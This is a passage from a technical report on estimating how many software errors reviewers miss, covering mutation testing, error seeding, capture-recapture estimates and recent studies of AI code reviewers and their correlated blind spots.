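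Other mutants are too easy to detect because they fail almost every test. The chapter recommends using only mutants that behave differently from the original program on a small share of the tests.

Two hypotheses support using mutants in place of real errors. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that a faulty program usually differs from a correct one by only a small change in the text. The *coupling effect* is that tests that detect simple errors also detect complicated ones. Even if both are true, reviewers may find mutants much more often than real errors.

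### Whether tests that catch mutants catch real errors

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, directly compared detection rates for real errors, hand-planted errors and mutants. Space, a program from the European Space Agency, had 38 known real errors, found during testing and use. Seven much smaller programs, the Siemens suite, contained errors that experienced programmers had planted by hand. For each program, Andrews and colleagues ran 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each on these errors and on mutants.

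| Program | Errors | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Real | 77% |
| Space | Mutants | 75% |
| Siemens suite | Planted by hand | 63% to 93%, depending on the program |
| Siemens suite | Mutants | 90% to 99%, depending on the program |

The test suites found mutants and real errors about equally often in Space, but they found the hand-planted errors less often than mutants in all seven Siemens programs. The programmers had tried to plant realistic errors, but the researchers who assembled the Siemens suite then discarded 38 percent of the candidates because too many tests detected them and another 18 percent because too few did. This selection determined how hard the remaining errors were to detect.

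Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants can represent real errors and that hand-planted errors make test suites look worse than they are. The conclusion about mutants depends on 38 errors in a single program, Space. The averages also hide large differences between test suites. The least effective suite found 53 percent of the real errors, while every suite found at least 65 percent of the mutants. Some of this spread is chance, because a rate based on 38 errors is much less precise than one based on roughly a thousand mutants.

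Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used far more real errors, 357 from five Java programs totalling 321,000 lines. They took each error from the project's records, along with the test that a developer had written to expose it. They checked whether the existing suite detected more mutants with this test added. If so, they called the real error coupled to those mutants.

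This was the case for 73 percent of the real errors. The researchers examined the other 95 by hand. Stronger versions of existing mutation operators would have covered 25 of them, and new operators another 7. The researchers found no suitable operator for the remaining 63, which included errors that no small, general change to the text would imitate.

The association arises partly because a new test often runs code that no earlier test reached, and so detects any mutants there. When the new test reached no additional code, it detected more mutants in only 59 percent of cases, and on average it detected two more.

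Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real errors, and the mutation score predicted detection better than the share of the code that a suite ran. The score helps a programmer choose between two test suites, but a seeding estimate requires planted and real errors to be detected at the same rate. The next table gives an invented example.

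| Test suite | Mutants detected | Real errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 75% | 25% |
| C | 90% | 30% |

The correlation here is perfect, and anyone choosing by mutation score would correctly pick suite C. But if the program contains 100 real errors, suite C finds 30 of them, and the seeding formula divides 30 by 0.9 to estimate a total of 33. Just and colleagues left equivalent mutants in their data, which did not matter for their purpose because they did not interpret the absolute mutation scores. Their study therefore supports using mutants to rank test suites but does not show that a mutation score can serve as the detection rate for real errors.

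### Real errors and mutants in the same hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted errors with real ones using AI reviewers. Each reviewer received a specification and a short module in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and had to judge from reading alone whether the module was correct. The twelve reviewers were based on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, with one model included both with and without extended thinking.

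For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct module and two faulty ones. One faulty module contained a real error that an AI model had made when trying to write the module from the specification. The other was a mutant of the correct module with one change, such as a swapped operator or an altered constant. In simulation, the correct module passed its tests and both faulty ones failed.

With twelve reviewers and 42 designs, there were 504 judgments of each kind.

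| | Real errors | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| 95% interval for the share missed | 3.7% to 7.9% | 0.8% to 3.4% |
| Correct modules wrongly rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The reviewers missed real errors about three times as often as mutants. Because both came from the same designs, differences in the size or subject of the designs cannot explain the gap. Size was a weakness of the comparison between Space and the Siemens programs, as Space was more than ten times as long as any of the others. Reviewers also judged the correct modules separately in each half of the experiment and rejected them about equally often, so greater suspicion in one half does not explain the gap either.

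Mahmud checked the difference with McNemar's test for paired results. Each pair consists of one reviewer's verdicts on the real error and the mutant in one design. The test uses only the pairs in which the reviewer caught one and missed the other, because the remaining pairs are no evidence of a difference. If real errors and mutants were equally hard to catch, either would be equally likely to be the one caught, and a split as uneven as the one observed would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments.

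That figure probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats all 504 pairs as independent. Twelve reviewers read the same 42 real errors, so one error that was unusually hard to spot could account for up to twelve misses. No individual reviewer's accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after correction for multiple comparisons, but the numbers for each reviewer are too small to show much.

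Still, ten reviewers missed fewer mutants than real errors, one missed the same number of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant but no real errors. Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest at detecting errors, accounted for 9 of the 28 missed real errors and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. Together, the other reviewers missed 19 of 462 real errors (4.1 percent) and 5 of 462 mutants (1.1 percent).

The detection rates were 94 percent for real errors and 98 percent for mutants. An estimate based on the mutants would be about 9 missed real errors instead of 28. When reviewers find nearly all errors, a small difference in detection rates can mean a large difference in the number missed.

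Some reviewers detected nearly every error because they rejected so many modules. In the main test of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed only 2 real errors but also rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules. If a reviewer rejected every module, it would miss no errors of either kind, and mutants would look exactly as hard to detect as real errors. Mahmud therefore had AI judges check whether the reviewers' explanations identified the actual error. The explanations did so in 94 percent of the correct detections. Counting only these lowers the overall detection rate in the main test from 96 to about 90 percent. Mahmud did not run this check on the mutants, so it is unclear how large the gap between mutants and real errors would be under this stricter definition.

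Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to find because they change a single visible element, while an AI-written error is surrounded by code that a model generated to look right. But in the full set of 50 mutants, reviewers missed 5 percent of those that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, close to the 5.6 percent for real errors. They missed less than 1 percent of the rest. Only ten mutants were of this type, but the result suggests that choosing mutants carefully could reduce the gap.

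The real errors needed checking too. In six of the 120 designs Mahmud started with, the supposedly faulty module was logically equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. Reviewers were right to accept these modules, but their acceptances made up 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Mahmud removed the six designs before comparing the real errors with mutants.

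The modules in the main test were 6 to 134 lines long, and half had 22 lines or fewer. Miss rates could be much higher for pull requests, which may change several files and require a reviewer to understand how they interact. The gap between real errors and mutants could also be different, because mutants are still one-line changes in a large program, while real errors can extend over many parts of it. Models may also have seen the correct versions of many of these modules in training. Every real error in the experiment had caused a simulation to fail, so the experiment did not include errors that pass all tests, which are among the errors organizations most need to estimate.

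### Errors that an agent makes by accident

An AI agent can also write the errors, as an alternative to using mutants. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in 128 existing software projects. In one, they told an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to introduce an error. In the other, they told it to invent and add a new feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test failed. They wanted training material for agents that repair software, but the comparison is also relevant to seeding.

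The table compares the two kinds of error with a third set, created by undoing human programmers' changes. Each repair rate is the share of errors that a model fixed.

| | Deliberate | Accidental | From human changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of files changed | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Average net lines added | 12 | 416 | 36 |
| Repair rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% | 63.5% |
| Repair rate, GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% | 68.7% |
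| Repair rate, GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% | 32.8% |

Sonwane and colleagues conclude that deliberate errors are simpler and less varied than accidental ones. The two stronger models did repair fewer of the accidental errors than of the deliberate ones, but GPT-4o repaired more. The size difference is harder to interpret because the 416 lines include the whole new feature, and the error may be in only one of them.

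In most of the deliberate errors, either the program's records of its own state became inconsistent or one part of the program altered data that another part was still using. The accidental errors were spread more evenly across categories, more like human errors. The prompt for deliberate errors may partly explain this difference, because nearly all the suggestions it listed involved shared or altered data.

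A repair rate also doesn't measure detection, because the repairing agent received a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to discover that an error exists.

Even so, there is a good argument for using accidental errors when an organization reviews the work of agents, because the real errors in agent-written code are also accidents that happened while an agent was trying to do something else. An organization could give its usual agent tasks like those it normally assigns, find some of the resulting errors by other means, and leave them in the work for reviewers to find. These errors would have the same origin as the ones it wants to count. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, tested AI reviewers with errors that a model had been instructed to write. The repair rates do not show that accidental errors are better substitutes for human errors, however. The rate for accidental errors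 was closer to the rate for human changes than the rate for deliberate errors was only for GPT-4o. For the two stronger models, it was further away.

Confirming accidental errors takes more work than making mutants. The organization needs a working copy of the project, a good set of tests, and enough attempts by the agent to produce failures. As agents improve, each error will take more attempts, so Sonwane and colleagues expect that their method may become less productive. Somebody must also check the failures, since a test may fail at random or because the new feature rightly changed the behavior it was checking.

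Relying on failed tests creates a further problem for seeding, because a pull request normally goes through automated tests that would expose the planted error before any reviewer read the code. The organization would have to withhold some tests and plant only errors that the withheld tests catch and the remaining tests miss. This would give a detection rate for errors that get past the usual tests, which is closer to what the organization wants to know. The sample would still exclude errors that no available test detects, and reviewers may find those less often.

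### Planting errors from past work

Organizations also have records of real errors from their own projects. *Fault-Based Testing* recommends basing planted errors on such records rather than on guesses, and warns that the typical errors probably differ between fields and perhaps between organizations. The most obvious candidates for planting are *escapes*, errors found only after the work was accepted. A programmer can restore the original error by reversing its correction.

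Just and colleagues used this technique to obtain their 357 real errors, and it took a lot of work. They began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as corrections. They could get the faulty version to run in 836 cases, and a test reproduced the error in 437. Many corrections also contained unrelated changes, which the researchers separated by hand, with two people checking each case. About 30 percent of the candidates were usable. Another drawback is that an AI reviewer might recognize an old error from its training data or find the correction in the project's history.

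A set of only escapes would be too hard, because reviewers have already missed every error in it. In the earlier example, a program has 50 easy errors, which reviewers find 90 percent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they find 10 percent of the time. One review finds 50 errors and misses 5 easy and 45 hard ones. If the organization later discovers all 50 escapes and plants them in similar work, another reviewer of the same ability will find only 9 of them, or 18 percent. That reviewer also finds 50 of the 100 real errors in the new work, so the seeding formula gives an estimate of 50 / 0.18, or about 278 real errors.

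Planting both errors that reviewers caught and errors that escaped corrects this bias if they are planted in the right proportions. Those proportions depend on the total number of escapes, including undiscovered ones. If the organization knows of only half the escapes in the example and plants those together with all the errors that the review caught, the measured detection rate is about 61 percent and the estimate is 82. This is much better than 278 but still too low, by an amount that depends on the undiscovered errors.

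### Planting errors by difficulty

Another remedy is to sort the planted errors by difficulty. An organization can have several reviewers look for the candidate errors, then group the errors into classes by how many reviewers find each one. Andrews and colleagues similarly suggest discarding mutants that many tests detect. That leaves a harder set, though, and a set with only hard errors makes the estimate too high. It is better to keep both easy and hard errors and estimate each class separately, as in the 1977 Air Force report's example of easy, medium and hard errors.

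Suppose reviewers find 95 percent of the easy planted errors and 25 percent of the hard ones, along with 95 easy and 5 hard real errors. Estimating each class separately gives 100 easy and 20 hard real errors, or 120 in total. If the organization had planted equal numbers of each and ignored the classes, it would have measured a detection rate of 60 percent and estimated 167 real errors. Separate estimates avoid any assumption about the mix of real errors, but the estimate for the hard class is very uncertain, since finding one more hard error would raise it by 4.

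To use this method, the organization also has to assign each real error to the right class. Knight and Ammann's experiment suggests that the type of error is not enough to determine its class, since errors of the same type varied in difficulty. It is more reliable to have the reviewers who classified the planted errors classify the real ones too. The calculation still leaves out real errors that are harder than any planted error in the hard class.

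If several reviewers search the same work, an organization can check whether its planted errors are much easier to find than the real ones. It takes the planted errors that at least one reviewer found and calculates what share of them every reviewer found, then does the same for the real errors. If the shares are 80 percent for planted errors and 30 percent for real ones, the planted errors are easier to find, and the estimate of missed errors will be too low. Similar shares are less conclusive because the comparison leaves out the real errors that every reviewer missed.

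## Overlap among AI reviewers

The inspection experiments suggest that an overlap estimate needs at least four reviewers, which is expensive with people but cheap with AI. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna search 1.1 million lines of code for about $15, then repeated the search nine times. However, extra reviewers improve the estimate only if they search independently, and AI models may well overlook the same errors.

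### Ten searches of the same code

PROBE tests how well AI agents find errors in a whole software project when nobody tells them where to look. Paina and colleagues took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and used AI models to go through the 13,254 changes that the projects' maintainers made over the next 18 months. The models picked out the changes that corrected an error and checked that the error had been there at the start. This produced a list of 2,457 errors, though the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 entries they checked by hand.

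Agents that searched a whole project in one session found less than 1 percent of the listed errors. The researchers therefore divided the projects into 740 groups of files and ran a separate session on each. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and effort setting | Listed errors found | Total findings | Findings on the list | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 8,285 | 6.7% | $1,185 |
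| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 6,636 | 7.1% | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 15.9% | 8,372 | 4.8% | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | 5,019 | 8.1% | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 7.9% | 3,472 | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 7.6% | 2,774 | 7.0% | $15 |

No model found more than 20.8 percent of the listed errors, and over 90 percent of each model's findings were not on the list. Most of these unlisted findings were probably real errors. A panel of AI judges, told to demonstrate each error by running the code, confirmed 84 percent of a sample. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93 percent of the findings that both had decided. In all nine disagreements, the panel had accepted a finding that the researcher rejected, so the panel may accept slightly too many.

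The ten Luna runs at medium effort produced 27,737 findings, which matching reduced to 7,472 distinct ones. An average run contained about 2,636 distinct findings, and another run repeated 57 percent of them, or about 1,500. An overlap estimate from two runs is therefore

2,636 × 2,636 / 1,500 ≈ 4,600

Two runs together report about 3,770 different findings, and the estimate implies that about 850 more remain. That is too low, since five runs reported 5,689 and ten reported 7,472. The estimate was also too low for Muse Spark 1.3, where two runs imply a total of about 12,300 but five runs reported 15,233.

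These totals include false findings, because nobody checked them all. They also depend on the matching, which an AI model did by judging 180,287 pairs of findings. The matching cost $1,007, while the ten searches cost about $150. With AI reviewers, working out which findings describe the same error can cost more than the reviews.

### Why the runs imply no finite total

Paina and colleagues tried three models of how findings recur from run to run. The simplest gives every possible finding the same chance of appearing in a run. Fitted to the ten Luna runs, it estimates that chance at 35 percent and the total number of possible findings at 7,577, only 105 more than the runs had already reported. It predicts that about 560 findings would appear in exactly one run and practically none in all ten, while the best-fitting model predicts about 2,950 and 550. The researchers rejected the simplest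 model because Luna reports some findings nearly every time and many others only rarely.

They also rejected a model in which the chances follow a beta distribution, one of the curves in Link's examples. The fit kept improving as the model included more findings with a chance close to zero, until the model reached a limit the researchers had set. Its estimate of the total therefore depended on that limit rather than on the data.

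The data ruled out every model except the third, called a stable-beta process, in which rarer findings are more numerous. With the values fitted to Luna, the number of findings roughly doubles with each tenfold drop in their probability of appearing, without end. The number of possible findings is therefore infinite, but each run contains a limited number because any particular rare finding hardly ever appears. Continuing the fitted curve gives about 9,600 distinct findings after 20 runs, 16,700 after 100 and 34,600 after 1,000. Chao's lower bound, calculated from the fitted counts for ten runs, is about 11,000, which the curve passes after about 30 runs.

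A program contains a finite number of errors, so, as Paina and colleagues point out, if new findings never stop coming, nearly all of the accumulated list must eventually be false. If the 20 projects contained 10,000 errors, for example, at least 40 percent of the findings after 100 runs would be false. Nobody has made 100 runs, and the total number of findings may level off before then, but ten runs were not enough to show where.

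The runs are more useful for predicting what another run would find. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates the chance that the next error encountered will be new by dividing the number of errors seen exactly once by the number of encounters so far. In tests on synthetic data, this estimate was slightly too high on average. For the Luna runs, it is about 2,950 out of 26,400, or 11 percent. The stable-beta model predicts about 275 new findings in an eleventh run, or 10 percent of that run's findings. An organization can therefore judge whether another run of the same kind is worth its cost without knowing how many errors such runs would never find.

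### Agreement with other runs and with maintainers

A Luna run found 57 percent of what another Luna run had found, but only 7.6 percent of the errors that the maintainers had fixed. Either figure could be used to estimate Luna's detection rate, but the first is more than seven times the second.

Part of the difference arises because agents and maintainers tend to catch different types of error. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 19 percent of the agents' findings and 10 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 8 percent of the findings and 18 percent of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more errors that appear only in a particular environment or on the screen, which an agent reading code is less likely to notice. But the gap remains within each type. Across 28 types, Luna runs agreed with each other at least 2.9 times more than with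 the maintainers, and the median was 6.3 times more.

Replacing the second Luna run with the maintainers in the overlap formula raises the estimated total from 4,600 to about 35,000. The lower estimate is too low because two runs of one model find the same things. The higher one may be much too high because agents and maintainers tend to find different errors and some of Luna's findings are false. An organization that only ran the model twice would get the lower estimate and have no reason to doubt it.

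Errors that are hard for Luna to find are mostly hard for other models too. When all nine Luna runs in a set had found a listed error, another model had an 87 percent chance of finding it, compared with 5 percent when none had. If the other models had found errors at random within each type, the chance would have been between 12 and 17 percent in every case. Replacing one of two Luna runs with a different model therefore does not remove unequal detectability.

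### Estimating the total from the dates of fixes

Paina and colleagues also estimated how many errors the maintainers would eventually fix, without comparing reviewers. As maintainers correct the errors that were present at the start, corrections of these errors should become rarer, and the speed of that decline indicates how many are left. The researchers measured time by the number of corrections a project had made rather than the calendar, because maintainers correct far more errors in some months than in others.

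They fitted three curves to 2,445 fixes in 17 of the projects. The exponential curve assumes that each remaining error always has the same chance of being the next one fixed. The Weibull curve lets this chance rise or fall over time, and the lognormal curve allows for many very late fixes. To test the curves, the researchers fitted them to the first half of each project's corrections and predicted the second half, in which the maintainers fixed 1,049 listed errors.

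| Curve | Predicted for the second half (actual: 1,049) | Fixed within 5 years | Fixed within 10 years | Ever fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

All three curves came within 12 percent of the actual number in the second half, but the largest of their eventual totals is about 50 times the next largest. The totals differ because the curves make different predictions for the distant future, for which there are no data. Paina and colleagues add that a curve with no further fixes after the 18 months would fit equally well. Their data therefore set no upper limit on the number of errors. The five-year estimates differ by only 13 percent, so a forecast with a time limit depends much less on the choice of curve, as long as the maintainers keep up their pace.

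The forecast covers only errors that maintainers eventually fix. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of the valid errors that agents report would remain unfixed for at least ten years. An organization counting its missed errors has to decide whether to include these unfixed ones.

### Several models in one team's code reviews

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analyzed code reviews from a working software team. Between April and June 2026, the team had two, three or four AI models separately review each piece of work. A person then decided which findings were real, using a draft prepared by a Claude model. The 18 pieces of work with a record of this process contained 154 confirmed errors.

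| Number of models that found the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 43 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 |

Stone did not estimate how many errors none of the models found, but Chao's formula gives a rough figure. With 87 errors found once and 43 found twice, it estimates 44 unseen errors if every piece had two reviewers, 59 if every piece had three and 66 if every piece had four. The total would then be about 200 to 220 errors, and the models together would have found 70 to 78 percent of them.

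This calculation is approximate, because the number of reviewers varied and the published counts do not separate the pieces with two reviewers from those with four. The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally capable, but Gemini 3.1 found 15 percent of the confirmed errors in the work it reviewed, while the other models found 47 to 64 percent. Such differences tend to raise the estimate. Shared blind spots lower it, probably by more than the differences raise it, given how often different models agree in PROBE.

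Stone could count only errors that at least one model had found, so the total is uncertain and the models' detection rates are too high. GPT-5.5 found 59.5 percent of the confirmed errors in its reviews. If the 44 to 66 unseen errors exist and are spread evenly over the work, its true rate was between 42 and 46 percent.

Stone concludes that a team gains most from adding a second provider, which raises the average share of confirmed errors found from 33.6 to 57.1 percent. These figures overstate the benefit because they count every error in work a provider never reviewed as one it missed. Kimi k2.6, for instance, found 47 of the 100 errors in the work it received, but its provider's share is calculated as 47 of 154.

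A Claude Opus model wrote some of the code, and another Opus session reviewed it. That reviewer missed errors that other companies' models caught, but it found six that no other model did, including some of the most serious. The team never had the same model review identical code twice, so no direct comparison supports Stone's recommendation to use a different model instead of repeating the same one. All the data come from a single organization and codebase, and Claude both reviewed the code and helped prepare the record of which findings were real.

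### How strongly AI judges share errors

Several studies have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes when they judge answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, using 1,000 cases that 100 people had also answered. All nine models were wrong in 51 cases. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

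The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always err together. Kohli converts this into an effective number of judges, where k is the actual number and ρ the average correlation:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Five are equivalent to about 2.0, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the figure above 2.6.

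*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an even higher correlation among the most capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Errors were about as strongly correlated among judges from different companies as among three Gemini models. Ten judges based on smaller open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

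The bias formula for the overlap estimate shows how much such correlations would matter in a review. Suppose a program has 100 errors and each of two reviewers finds half of them.

| Correlation | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.21 | 70 | 83 | 13 | 30 |
| 0.39 | 65 | 72 | 7 | 35 |
| 0.56 | 61 | 64 | 3 | 39 |

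As the correlation rises, the reviewers miss more errors, but the estimate of how many they missed falls. The judges in these studies chose between given answers, though, and reviewers who search a program for errors may be more or less strongly correlated than those judges were.

Choosing models from different families may not reduce shared errors much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family, but both models accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent). A second way of reading the verdicts gave 8.9 percent across families and 8.4 percent within them. Two models that each make many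 errors will often make the same one by coincidence, even if their errors are only weakly correlated. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore do more to reduce the errors both reviewers miss than choosing a more different one.

Combining leading models with smaller open-weight ones looks more promising. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups' errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's votes were slightly less accurate than those of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5 percent versus 93.3 percent). The set of reviewers that best estimates how many errors were missed may therefore miss more errors than another set would.

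### More readings and more effort

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports repeated AI reviews of code with known faults. The code included 110 short Python functions that passed the tests the reviewer could see but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra read each function eight times, deciding each time whether to block it. A single reading blocked 10.7 percent of the functions on average, and 30.0 percent were blocked at least once. If the readings had been independent and the faults equally easy to detect, about 60 percent would have been blocked at least once.

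These results can test an overlap estimate because the true number of faulty functions, 110, is known. Together, the eight readings blocked 33 of them. Leaving one reading out lowers the share blocked by an average of 1.93 percentage points, which means that 17 functions were each blocked by only one reading. The jackknife estimate is 33 + (7/8) × 17, or about 48 faulty functions, less than half the true number.

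The estimate was even worse for a model from the company whose model had written the code. Dong ran it at a setting that makes answers nearly the same each time, and its verdict varied on only 3 of the 110 functions. In eight readings it blocked four functions, two of them only once, so the jackknife gives a total of about six. The model had found many more problems but rated them too minor to block the code.

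Reviewing with more models caught more of the faults but also blocked correct functions. Twenty readings by models from three families blocked 48.2 percent of the faulty functions and 36 percent of the correct ones. After forty readings by models from six families, 32 faulty functions had passed every time. Two AI raters judged that for 25 of these, the written specification did not settle what the hidden test expected. A reviewer with only the specification could hardly have known that those 25 were wrong.

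In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether a model finds more errors at higher effort settings. Three Claude models reviewed 90 proposed corrections, or patches, to Django, a framework for building websites. AI agents wrote the patches, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the wrong patches at low effort, 29 at medium and 30 at high.

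If each wrong patch counts as one error, two reviews by the same model also yield an overlap estimate. The true total in every row of the table is 55.

| Reviews compared | Rejected at lower effort | Rejected at higher effort | Rejected at both | Correlation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low and high | 18 | 30 | 17 | 0.56 | 32 |
| Opus 5.5, medium and high | 29 | 30 | 28 | 0.89 | 31 |
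| Sonnet 5.5, medium and high | 22 | 28 | 20 | 0.65 | 31 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium and high | 20 | 27 | 16 | 0.47 | 34 |

Opus at medium and high effort together rejected 31 patches, and the estimate implies that they missed none, but they missed 24 of the 55 errors. At high effort, Opus rejected 17 of the 18 patches it had rejected at low effort, and 13 others. That overlap makes the high-effort review look almost complete, but it found only 30 of the 55 errors. Repeating a review at the same effort was even less informative, as Opus changed no verdicts when it reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort.

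The true number of missed errors may be lower than 24. Shen and colleagues had an AI model judge whether the original problem report required the behavior that each patch got wrong, and the model judged that it did not for 32 of the 55 patches. Some of the patches that the reviewers "missed" may therefore have been acceptable. The sample also includes only errors that had already passed one set of tests, so it lacks easier errors that would have raised the detection rates.

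In PROBE, more effort and more runs both increased the number of errors found. Luna found 5.3 percent of the errors on the maintainers' list at the lowest effort and 17.3 percent at the highest. Five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7 percent, compared with 15.9 percent for one run. Repeating a review can therefore find more errors, even if the overlap between runs does not indicate how many errors remain.

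A second model sometimes catches an error that the first lacks the knowledge to detect. Zietsman (2026) planted one error in each of five functions that depend on specialized rules, and had four AI tools review each function five times. Only Gemini noticed that one function had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and it did so in all five reviews. Claude defended the swapped values as the official rule every time. None of the 20 reviews of another function caught an error in a rule for coding medical diagnoses. Claude and OpenAI's Codex found the same three errors, so an overlap estimate based on these two would have put the total at three instead of five. Five errors are far too few to measure how often a second model helps, and Zietsman chose them to be difficult.

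### Combining AI with other kinds of checks

A reviewer that works differently from an AI model may have different blind spots. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares AI reviewers with a static analyzer, a program that checks code for security problems without running it. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the cases of SQL injection (a way of attacking databases) that the analyzer had reported, but none of the cases of insecure data transmission. The analyzer's maker published the comparison and used the analyzer's findings as the answer key, so the comparison can't measure what the analyzer missed.

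Very different methods can also overlap too little. Takamatsu and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to count the citations in a set of documents by searching for labels and for names. Authors usually need only a label or a name, so a citation found by one search is less likely to turn up in the other. This negative dependence makes the estimated total too high.

Dong had a better result in another experiment, which used 140 sets of scientific data with planted faults. A conventional program that compared the data with their documentation flagged 92 sets, an AI reviewer flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Both must have flagged 45, so the overlap estimate is 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133. This implies that they missed 21 faults, when they actually missed 28. Counting only AI findings that described the planted fault gives an estimate of about 131. The correlation between the two checkers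 was only 0.07, far below that between two reviews by the same Claude model. However, this is a single result on planted faults in data, and another conventional program might overlap with the AI reviewer much more or much less.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found a similar contrast when counting the actions of AI agents instead of errors. In a working test system, Theodoro shut down the software that forwarded two kinds of log, so both lost records at the same time. An estimate based on these logs alone gave a 95 percent interval that contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the state in which the agents left the system, raised this to 269. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, and counting those as failures gives 269 of 300.

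Even three records did not give reliable estimates when the losses depended on the type of action. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20 percent more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95 to 19 percent, while the intervals barely widened.

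## Evidence from working organizations

Experimenters can compare an estimate with a known number of errors, but a working organization knows only the errors that people have found, so it has to wait for missed errors to be discovered. These later discoveries can show that an estimate was too low, but not that it was too high. If an overlap estimate implies 5 missed errors and users later report 12, the estimate was too low. If they report 2, the other 3 may still be undiscovered or may never have existed.

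### The first industrial estimates

Eick and colleagues, who brought capture-recapture to software in 1992, used data from 13 review sessions at AT&T. The sessions covered requirements and designs for new features, and Eick and colleagues estimated the errors left in each document from the reviewers' separate lists. Takamatsu and colleagues point out that nobody knew the true numbers. Eick and colleagues were still following the features through later development when they published. Five years later, Briand and colleagues wrote that no study of software documents had yet compared the predicted number of remaining errors with the actual number. The AT&T sessions therefore show that a company can collect the lists the method needs, but not that its estimates were right.

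*The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), a column on measuring computer security, describes a second study from the same company, published by Vander Wiel and Votta in 1993. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had been using a quota for design reviews, which required each reviewer to find between a minimum and a maximum number of errors per page. Vander Wiel and Votta wanted a better method and would have liked to test capture-recapture on real reviews. They called this impossible because they could not control how likely each reviewer was to find each error and could never have collected enough reviews for a significant result. They used simulations instead.

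Evidence from later projects is sparse. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, used requirements documents with naturally occurring errors, which students had written for a real project and later used to build software. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, so a single correction factor would not have worked for both.

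Some engineers have learned to make such estimates in training. The appendix *Software Inspections* in *Introduction to the Team Software Process*, a textbook on a set of procedures for small engineering teams, teaches a way to estimate how many errors remain after an inspection and gives two examples. A textbook is weak evidence of routine use, and Ahrefors and colleagues still found a shortage of practical experience twelve years after the AT&T study.

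### Counting security vulnerabilities

Geer wanted to use capture-recapture to answer a question from the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who had asked whether vulnerabilities, errors that an attacker can exploit, are sparse or dense in software. Fixing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but makes almost no difference if it has six thousand. Geer suggested hiring three or more teams to attack the same program independently, or having three or more firms analyze its code, and comparing their results. At the time, Geer knew of nobody who had tried this for undiscovered vulnerabilities.

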